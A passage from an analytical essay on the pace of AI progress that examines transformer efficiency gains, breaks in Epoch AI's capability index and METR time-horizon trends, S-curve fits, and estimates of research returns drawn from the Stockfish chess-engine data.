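The last figure is for a transformer with the components and training recipe of the early years, so it leaves out later refinements.

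The extrapolation reaches a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, some 65,000 times what the largest transformer in the experiments needed. That model took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all innovations together had raised efficiency 3,360-fold by 2023. When they made the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger than measured, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also admit that better settings for large LSTMs may exist, since few people have looked for them.

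The 2017 figure is more reliable because it needs a much shorter extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with an estimate of 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ operations from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). That estimate is lower but of the same order of magnitude.

If developers train each model with 4.1 times the compute of the year before, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, such a change would speed up the yearly fall in the avoidable part of the loss from about 9 per cent with LSTMs to 12 per cent with transformers. That is a kink with a ratio of 1.4, much smaller than the one in the ImageNet record. The switch would also bring a level jump. A 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth in compute, so by AI Impacts' measure the transformer would have been a discontinuity of about three years if the whole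 gain had arrived at once and LSTMs had been improving only through extra compute. Both conditions are doubtful, and the first matters for the objection below.

### A crossover along the axis of compute

The power laws fitted to the LSTM and the transformer cross near 10¹³ operations of training compute, which a single modern graphics chip could complete in seconds. This figure is rough because it is a thousandth of the smallest run in the fit. Every serious laboratory in 2017 was training with far more compute than that, so the transformer overtook the LSTM essentially as soon as it was invented.

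A later successor might not overtake until a much larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues sorted past advances into those whose benefit depends on compute and those that help at any scale, then tested both kinds on a small model. The compute-dependent advances made no difference at best and slightly hurt performance at worst. All of them directly changed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words are relevant to the current one. A small laboratory that ran only this experiment could reasonably have rejected them.

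If a successor overtakes at a compute level C\*, and the leading laboratories now train with C₀ and multiply that by g each year, the frontier's kink comes after

ln(C\*/C₀) / ln g

years. For instance, let C\* be 100 times today's largest training run. At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, the kink arrives in 3.3 years. If compute only doubles each year, it arrives in 6.6. And a laboratory with a hundredth of the leaders' budget, growing at the same 4.1 times a year, would see its own kink 3.3 years after theirs. A shortage of chips could therefore delay a kink although research carries on at the same pace, and a surge of investment could bring one forward with no new idea behind it.

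More compute also makes a successor easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers a world where nobody had found the transformer by 2026. It argues that even a badly built transformer would then obviously beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times more efficient than the LSTM instead of 1,000 times.

After the crossover, the measured gain keeps growing as long as compute does. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. Nobody invents anything during the series. So a chart of software efficiency can have a steep slope after a crossover or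 none, depending on which old algorithm its author chose as the reference. This also affects estimates of r, which start from such charts.

Forethought calculated how much of the historical efficiency gain depends on growing compute, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. (That version gave the transformer a 91-fold gain at 2017 compute, instead of 77-fold.) By these figures, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have improved only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations.

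### One step or many small ones?

Some researchers doubt that deep learning or the transformer arrived in a single step. Translation systems had combined attention with recurrent networks since about 2014, and the 2017 transformer design brought together several ideas of different ages. AlexNet likewise combined convolutional networks with fast training on graphics chips and dropout, a new technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Small improvements continued afterwards. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an informal race to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations. If progress is mostly made of such steps, the frontier should be nearly smooth, and "paradigm shift" would be a label imposed on one of them in hindsight.

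Gundlach and colleagues tested this objection by ablation, removing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the changes they tried gave less than a twofold gain, and common learning-rate schedules hardly differed from one another. The gains also overlapped, so a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at this small scale, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate estimates. Multiplying the gains from a long list of published improvements will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

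These refinements also had little effect on how steeply performance improved with compute. An older-style transformer, with four components that later designs replaced, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067, so the steeper improvement came with the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

For the compute of 2023, the estimated contributions are as follows. Gains multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.

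| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

On these numbers, progress was "more punctuated", as Gundlach and colleagues put it, than a smooth exponential would suggest. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger than 3,360. Many minor innovations and better data may explain the gap, or the 22,000 may be too high. Even if small steps explained the whole gap, the transformer would still account for nearly 60 per cent of the total on the logarithmic scale.

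The smallest steps may also include another scale-dependent change, mixture of experts, which can look like a minor refinement in a small experiment. The 2.6-fold remainder includes a fixed twofold gain for it, but Forethought points to two other studies which found that the gain grows with compute. The gain was 7 times for 10²² operations in one study and 20 times for 10²⁰ in the other.

The ablations show less about the transformer itself, because the experiments test it as a whole. They don't show how much of its advantage was already available to LSTMs with attention in 2015, or how much came from each idea in the 2017 design. The 77-fold gain could well have reached the frontier in several steps over a few years, which would weaken the case for a level jump in 2017. It would weaken the case for a kink less, since a series of small inventions can still end in a design that improves faster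 with compute than the one it replaces.

### Waves of ideas after each breakthrough

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) finds S-curves in a different kind of record, a set of 7.18 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. The study treats each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea enters the count when it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. It leaves after three consecutive years below that standard, though it can re-enter later.

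The share of new ideas rises sharply after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then declines each time. For the number of living ideas, Lu and colleagues fitted separate logistic curves to the periods before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling, but towards the end of each period the count fell below the curve instead of levelling off at the ceiling. The shortfall was slight in the period after AlexNet and severe in the period after the transformer. They see the start of a similar decline after large language models, but say the data since 2022 are too limited to support a definite claim.

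The curves are weak evidence for S-shaped growth. Each has six adjustable parameters, including the year the decline begins, and the middle period has at most six yearly values. Such a curve could fit almost any smooth rise followed by a dip. The researchers also chose the boundaries between periods in advance, so the fits are not evidence that the breaks belong at AlexNet and the transformer. The surges in new ideas are better evidence for those breaks, because they are visible in the yearly figures without a fitted curve. Some of the rise in living ideas may reflect the growth of the field, since the ten-paper threshold is easier to meet when researchers publish more.

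More importantly for the frontier, the study counts ideas in papers and doesn't measure performance. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute even if nobody publishes a new idea, so a paradigm's performance can keep improving after researchers run out of new ideas for it. A burst of new vocabulary may also produce nothing that works better.

The idea counts may be more useful for understanding where the next successor will come from. Lu and colleagues found that almost 54 per cent of 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, systems and theory ended in AI. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025. They also found that inequality in research attention across keywords, measured from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, stayed flat through the deep-learning boom of 2012, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer.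 They conclude that a winning paradigm depletes the variety of research from which its replacement would have come. Convolutional networks survived years of neglect because a few people kept working on them, and on this view fewer researchers are now doing the same for today's unfashionable methods.

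## Did reasoning models bend the frontier in 2024?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Developers teach these models to reason in writing mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of having the model imitate text. If reasoning models overtook ordinary language models as a successor paradigm, the frontier should have a kink around September 2024. Two widely used measures show faster progress since 2024. But the best estimates put the start of the speed-up several months before the o1 release, and its estimated size depends heavily on where the earlier trend starts.

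### How Epoch AI fitted the break

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-curve:

score = σ(α(b) · [C(m) − D(b)]), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Fitting all the scores at once puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit uses no release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and the ECI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

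Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It keeps only the 17 that set a record and fits two straight lines that meet at a date τ:

E(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of τ, chose the best a, b and c for each, and kept the τ with the smallest squared error. The result was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after, or 1.85 times as steep. (The headline figure is a 90 per cent acceleration.)

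Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two statistics that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit did better by a factor of 13.5 on one statistic and 5.7 on the other. It also did better in 80 to 90 per cent of resampled data sets, depending on the statistic. The 90 per cent interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. There is therefore fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but only weak evidence of its size and date.

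Ho and colleagues had found almost the same break, a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024. They had set the threshold for detecting an acceleration at a factor of two, so this one falls just short. When they ran the procedure on simulated records with a constant pace, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend the procedure only for flagging cases for further investigation.

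Neither analysis compared the kink with a smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did, by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and testing how well each predicted the following six months. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest described the data best. The reasoning line began with a jump and was two to three times as steep as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the test doesn't firmly establish a kink.

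The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest because a computer can check the answers. There is much less evidence about work that is hard to check.

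### How much faster depends on the baseline

Epoch AI has since published a longer record, using ECI data from 1 September 2026. Each pace in this table is simply the difference between the first and last scores.

| Part of the record | ECI | Duration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 126.2 to 130.0 | 15 months | 3.0 points a year |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 130.0 to 135.8 | 12 weeks | a step of 5.8 points |
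| o1-preview to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 135.8 to 162.5 | 21 months | 15.4 points a year |

By these figures, progress after o1-preview was five times as fast as before June 2024, far more than Epoch AI's factor of 1.85. If we count the step as part of the earlier period, the old pace becomes 6.4 points a year and the factor falls to 2.4. Epoch AI's old pace is higher, at 8.3 points a year, because its series begins in December 2021 and so includes the record's rise from 104 to nearly 119 points over the next few months. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but says that leaving them out doesn't change its conclusions much.

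GPT-4 is also an uncertain starting point. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the pace up to June 2024 could have been anywhere from zero to about 7 points a year. Even 7 points a year is only half the later pace, so progress probably accelerated, but this record is too imprecise to tell whether its speed doubled or quintupled.

Revisions to the index changed scores too little to create the acceleration. Adding a benchmark changes the fit for every model, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven new benchmarks went into the ECI in the summer of 2026. But the scores of record-setting models moved by little more than a point at most between Epoch AI's two tables.

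The date for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matters more. The older table lists it at 132.3 points in May 2024, while the newer one lists two versions, at 127.2 points in May and 132.7 in September. The older entry seems to combine the September version's score with the May version's date. Using that entry makes the frontier rise by about 5 points a year up to June 2024 instead of 3, and halves the step to o1-preview to 3 points. Dating the high score four months too early probably also moved the fitted break towards the spring.

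### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It gives models about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The chance that a model completes a task of length t is assumed to be

p = σ(β·[log h − log t]),

where β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon.

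METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeats the calculation with more tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

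The ranges are METR's confidence intervals. METR gives none for the figures since 2024, which are based on few models. On both suites, growth is faster over shorter periods.

Part of the measured speed-up since 2023 comes from the choice of tasks. When METR switched task suites, its estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The switch cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

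METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake with a similar effect. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so growth looked faster than it was. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, but this changes the trend only slightly. In METR's January table, from before the fix, the horizon rises from 3.6 minutes for the GPT-4 of November 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 two years later, a doubling every 116 days. Taking the full 20 per cent off the second figure lengthens the doubling time to 122 days.

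The larger problem is a shortage of hard tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Better performance can also lower the estimate. When METR changed the data to show the model succeeding at every task under 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed the 50 per cent line earlier.

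Errors in the task lengths also push up recent horizons. METR roughly estimates that correcting for them would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, and it can't rule out 60. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 60 per cent lower than reported, the horizon would still have doubled about every 130 days since the GPT-4 of November 2023, much faster than once every seven months. METR's data therefore support faster growth since 2024 fairly well, but not a doubling time as exact as 89 days.

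METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index also agree closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability scores into time horizons. Their slopes before and after April 2024 convert to doubling times of about 195 and 100 days, close to METR's figures. But this agreement is not independent confirmation, because they fitted the formula to METR's horizons and both measures include a lot of programming.

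### Why is the break too early?

Epoch AI's break comes five months before the release of o1-preview, and its interval ends on 19 August 2024, also before the release. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, also finds a break before o1-preview in METR's data. The post repeatedly removes a fifth of the record-setting models and refits the break. Half of the resulting dates fall between late February and early May 2024, and very few are later. The date also depends on who does the fitting, since Epoch AI's own fit to METR's data puts the break in October 2024, with an acceleration of 40 per cent.

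The early date of the break may be partly an artefact. A fit that makes its two lines meet cannot represent a jump. If the frontier jumps and then climbs faster, the fitted line has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level in time. We can estimate the size of this effect from Epoch AI's later analysis, which gives separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day of o1-preview's release, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other and rising about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024. A continuous fit could therefore date the break to the spring even if nothing changed until September.

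But non-reasoning models had begun to improve faster before September. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year apart, then by 11 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Release schedules probably exaggerate the contrast, but a simple crossover still doesn't explain why non-reasoning models sped up just as reasoning models were overtaking them.

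On METR's original suite, the incumbent paradigm briefly retook the lead. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts as a non-reasoning model, came out six weeks after o1-preview and had a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. OpenAI's full o1 overtook it in December. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the important change was the training method, and the long written reasoning that gives reasoning models their name came later. Epoch AI says that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning, so the dates alone can't separate their effects. Better training data is another possible cause. AI systems may also have sped up AI research, but testing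 that requires a different kind of evidence.

Comparing models built on the same base gives a cleaner estimate of what reasoning training adds. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model, and the "thinking" version scored 5.7 points higher than the other. Both gaps are close to the 5.8-point step at o1-preview, so reasoning seems to have brought a one-time jump of about 6 points. By AI Impacts' measure, that equals just under two years of progress at the earlier pace of 3 points a year, or five months at the pace since.

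A jump doesn't explain why the slope stayed higher afterwards. Epoch AI's rough estimates don't support larger training runs as the explanation either. They put GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10²⁵, a threefold increase in 29 months. Training computation for notable models in general grew much faster, at fourfold a year. The estimate for GPT-5 could be off by a factor of three either way, and these figures leave out the computation models use when they answer.

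*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, points instead to the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's notes, o3's reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much compute as its initial training, and xAI's launch slides implied that the two were equal for Grok 4 a few months later. Going from a tenth to equality increases reinforcement learning tenfold but multiplies total training compute by only 1.8. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. If this made the frontier steeper, the effect should be temporary, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of spending.

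### One S-curve or two?

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data might show a plateau approaching. They used METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and first fitted a single S-curve:

h(d) = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, came out at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection far in the future. The main reason for the difference is probably that Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR worked with logarithms. An error of one minute would be enormous for GPT-2 on a logarithmic scale, but it hardly matters if recent models have horizons of over a hundred minutes. Fitting in minutes therefore gives the last few models most of the influence.

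Their second model separates base ability from reasoning:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)·k),

where k is 1 for a model that reasons and 0 for one that doesn't. When b and r are both S-curves, the base curve has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models were running out of room just as reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total growing. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

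Their theorem about products of S-curves, described earlier, explains how such a series can look exponential. For k technologies (k is now a number) with midpoints at α, 2α, …, kα, the product is

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

Between time zero and the last midpoint, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²). The proof divides the curves into two groups. Those past their midpoints have a combined value between a quarter and one, so they barely affect the result, while each of the others is still close to an exponential. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a growth rate of about k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero, so growth must end if the number of technologies is fixed. The theorem doesn't establish whether researchers will find another one, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to others.

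They compare the fits by mean squared error. The last column gives the square root, a typical error in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

This ranking is weak evidence for S-curves because the single S-curve, which came first, is the only model in the table that was optimised for the test. Ge and colleagues fitted it to errors in minutes, but they fitted their two-part models to the probability of success on tasks. This is why the model with two exponentials has an error eight times as large as METR's, even though it could have matched METR's single exponential with γ₂ set close to zero.

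Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the losses differ. They also note that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply together. They don't claim to have ruled out exponential growth, and they present the plateau as a plausible alternative.

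Later models have far exceeded the single S-curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which this curve puts around June 2025. METR's records were then close to 100 minutes, so the ceiling must be about 200. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data behind the curve and reached 289 minutes on the same suite, although the lower bound of its confidence interval was 110. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, or 7 hours on the private tasks alone. Changes to the task suite can't explain a gap that large.

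The two-part model has done better, but its forecast was also too low. Extending METR's seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025 gives a little over three hours by February 2026, and the two-part forecast for that date was similar. Opus 4.6 reached about four times that level, or a little over twice that level on the private tasks. The early inflection for base models also has little support in the ECI, since non-reasoning models were still improving quickly in the winter of 2024–25. Epoch AI stops tracking them separately after GPT-4.5, so the record doesn't show whether they slowed later.

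Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten ranks this analysis first in a mock "hall of fame" of S-curves announced too early, and cites the next model released as the refutation. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but he objects when people expect this to happen at the moment they look, without a model of what would cause it. For people without such a model, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a process lasts on average about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years continues for at least s more with probability T/(T + s). If the trend is dated from 2019, it is seven years old and has a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years.

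The result depends on which trend the formula is applied to. AI progress in general may be seven years old, but the faster slope dates only from 2024. The formula gives a two-year-old trend a 50 per cent chance of ending within two more years. Alexander's argument works well against a confident prediction of a plateau, but it gives much less support for expecting the recent pace to continue.

### Has the faster pace held?

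On the ECI, the pace of improvement has held steady since the first reasoning models. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini, which was released on the same day as o1-preview and scored slightly higher, to GPT-5 in August 2025. It then rose by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI likewise describes the reasoning frontier as a straight line with a slope of 14 points a year. No model had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, when Epoch AI took its data, but twelve weeks without a new record is too short to indicate a slowdown. In early 2025 the record stood for fifteen weeks without any lasting change in pace.

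This steadiness is also modest evidence against Ge and colleagues' reasoning curve. Percentage growth under their two-part model peaks before the inflection of June 2026 and then declines. The ECI roughly tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so such a decline should have lowered the index's slope over the past year. But the conversion between the two measures is rough, and the decline could have been small at first.

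METR's horizons don't establish whether progress has since sped up. Opus 4.6's result suggests that it might have, since its horizon is more than twice the 320 minutes in METR's January table for Opus 4.5, released only ten weeks earlier. But most of that increase disappears on the private tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the expanded suite is already nearly saturated. Until METR adds longer tasks, a model twice as capable could get almost the same score.

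## How do researchers estimate the returns to AI software research?

Faster progress on the ECI or on METR's tasks doesn't tell us whether AI research done by AI systems would keep speeding itself up. That depends on how much software improves when more research goes into it. Economists usually describe this relationship with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy:

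(1/A)·(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ.

A is software efficiency, so the left side is its growth rate, and I is the research input. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5 and a constant research input, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The returns parameter is

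r = λ/β,

and it gives the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so research input is proportional to efficiency, I = cA. Putting this into the Jones law gives

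(1/A)·(dA/dt) = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β (that is, if r is above 1), the growth rate rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

For r above 1, the solution is

A(t) = A₀·[1 − (λ−β)·g₀·t]^(−1/(λ−β)),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. This reaches infinity at time 1/((λ−β)·g₀), although any real process would run into some limit first. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.2, and suppose that efficiency is growing at a rate of one doubling a year when the loop closes. Each doubling is then about 7 per cent quicker than the one before, and the solution becomes infinite after 14.4 years. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, r is still 1.2 but the time is only 7.2 years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast.

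The threshold also depends on what A measures. Replacing A with its square would double r and move the threshold to 2. The threshold is 1 only when A is the efficiency with which software turns computation into research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the available data often measure something else, such as the computation needed to train an image classifier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem for AI in general. Estimates of r use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether research improves the efficiency of running a model at the same rate.

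### When r is a ratio of growth rates

Many estimates of r come from dividing the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research input, g_I. Taking logarithms of the Jones law and differentiating shows when this works:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ·g_I − β·g_A.

On a steady path, efficiency grows at a constant rate, so the left side is zero and g_A/g_I = λ/β = r. Off that path,

g_A/g_I = r − [d(ln g_A)/dt] / (β·g_I).

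The ratio is higher than r when efficiency growth is slowing and lower when it is speeding up. When input grows steadily, efficiency growth approaches the steady path, but closing half of a small gap takes about ln 2/(λ·g_I) years. With λ at 0.5 and input growing by 30 per cent a year, that is almost five years, and many AI data sets do not cover much more time than that.

### Four methods

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this growth ratio, which needs only two averages, with three more demanding methods. The ratio works well on the steady path. It also works well when λ is large and input keeps rising, because efficiency then adjusts quickly to the current level of research.

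With more data, a researcher can use linear regression. The logarithm of the Jones law is approximately a straight-line relationship:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln I + error.

This fails if A stalls or falls, because its growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. It also separates β from λ poorly when A and I rise together. In the American data that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974, so 67 years of data distinguish the two exponents only about as well as three independent observations would. The ratio of the exponents is easier to estimate than either one alone.

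Maximum likelihood starts from the exact solution between two dates:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ·∫ I(t)^λ dt.

Between two dates, A^β rises in proportion to the research done, with research input raised to the power λ. The researcher then adds randomness, so that the same amount of research can yield different gains, and looks for the parameters that make the observed history most probable. This method handles years in which efficiency falls, but it needs many dated observations and a good model of the randomness.

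Bayesian updating uses the same random law but starts with a prior, the range of values that the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. It can produce an estimate from a single observation, but that estimate depends a lot on the prior. Erdil and colleagues chose very wide priors for λ and β, which gave r a prior median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

The methods give similar estimates on the American data. Dividing productivity growth of 1.41 per cent a year by research input growth of 5.15 per cent gives 0.27. Bloom and colleagues reported 0.32, and maximum likelihood gives 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is positive. But the same fit can't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. That possibility makes the agreement less reassuring, because all three estimates rely on the same measure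 of research.

### The Stockfish study

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Developers propose changes, and a network of computers called Fishtest tests them. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as their measure of research input.

They measured output with 255 data points based on the engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They converted ratings into equivalents of computing time using a rule from the Stockfish project on how much extra time improves play. A gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by e^(ΔE/143). A version that is 99 points stronger therefore counts as twice as efficient, because it plays about as well as the old version would with double the time.

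In 2020, developers added a small neural network, known as NNUE, to evaluate positions, and efficiency jumped. A jump that large would be practically impossible if random variation followed the usual bell curve, and fitting a model with that assumption could bias the exponents. Erdil and colleagues therefore used stable distributions, a family that includes the bell curve but also allows far more extreme values, and restricted the jumps to upward ones. Their model treats the neural network as an extremely lucky draw from the same process that produces routine patches. Jumps of that size were still rare when they simulated the fitted model.

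| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate of r is only 1.2 standard errors below 1, so it doesn't rule out self-accelerating progress. Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than any other domain and calls the result weak evidence against an explosion.

The growth ratio gives a much higher estimate of r. Tests grew by 23 per cent a year and efficiency by 55 per cent, so the ratio is 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. At the fitted value, 23 per cent growth in tests supports only 19 per cent growth in efficiency on the steady path. With λ at 0.39, closing half of a small gap to that path takes nearly eight years, and the whole record covers about a decade. In the fitted model, Stockfish therefore improved much faster than its sustainable pace for most of the period, partly because early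 improvements were easier and partly because of the lucky jump.

A statistical test rejects λ = 0 with a p-value of 0.004, so research input does seem to matter here, unlike in the American data. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest. The version with a free λ made the later data about 16 times as probable as the version with λ = 0 did (a difference of 2.79 natural-log units). They chose the 80 per cent mark so that the jump would fall in the first part. With an earlier cut, neither version was fitted to data that showed large jumps were possible, and the comparison depended mainly on which one happened to assign a higher probability to the 2020 data. A model of this kind can accommodate a change of paradigm once its data include one, but it gives little warning of the first.

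The estimates also depend on how the law models randomness. In one version, all research done at the same moment shares the same luck, while in another each unit of research has its own. The Stockfish fit uses a third version, in which more research acts like a faster clock, speeding up both steady progress and random swings. According to Erdil and colleagues, the first two versions give substantially different estimates of λ, β and r in practice, although their equations differ in only one term. The standard error of 0.15 comes from refitting a single version a hundred times, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which version to use.

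Another problem is endogeneity, meaning the input may respond to the output. People may run more tests when the engine looks promising, and the data would then show research and progress rising together even if progress came first. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found none with enough data. They think their estimates could be too high or too low as a result.

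It is also unclear whether Fishtest counts the right kind of research. The ideas behind neural networks came from decades of work outside computer chess, and the input includes none of that work. Tests also use computing time, and an automated programmer could propose many more patches without having more machines to test them on. The value of r estimated from tests is therefore not quite the same as the value for researchers.

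Despite these doubts, other models already use the estimate. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, multiplies the Stockfish λ of about 0.4 by 0.35 to convert spending into research labour. It uses the result, 0.14, as its default value for returns to software spending.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

For most software, only an average rate of improvement is available. Erdil and colleagues applied the Bayesian method to four such cases. As their input, they used the number of people who had published papers on each subject, as listed in the academic database OpenAlex.

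| Domain | Efficiency doubled every | r, median (90% interval) | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
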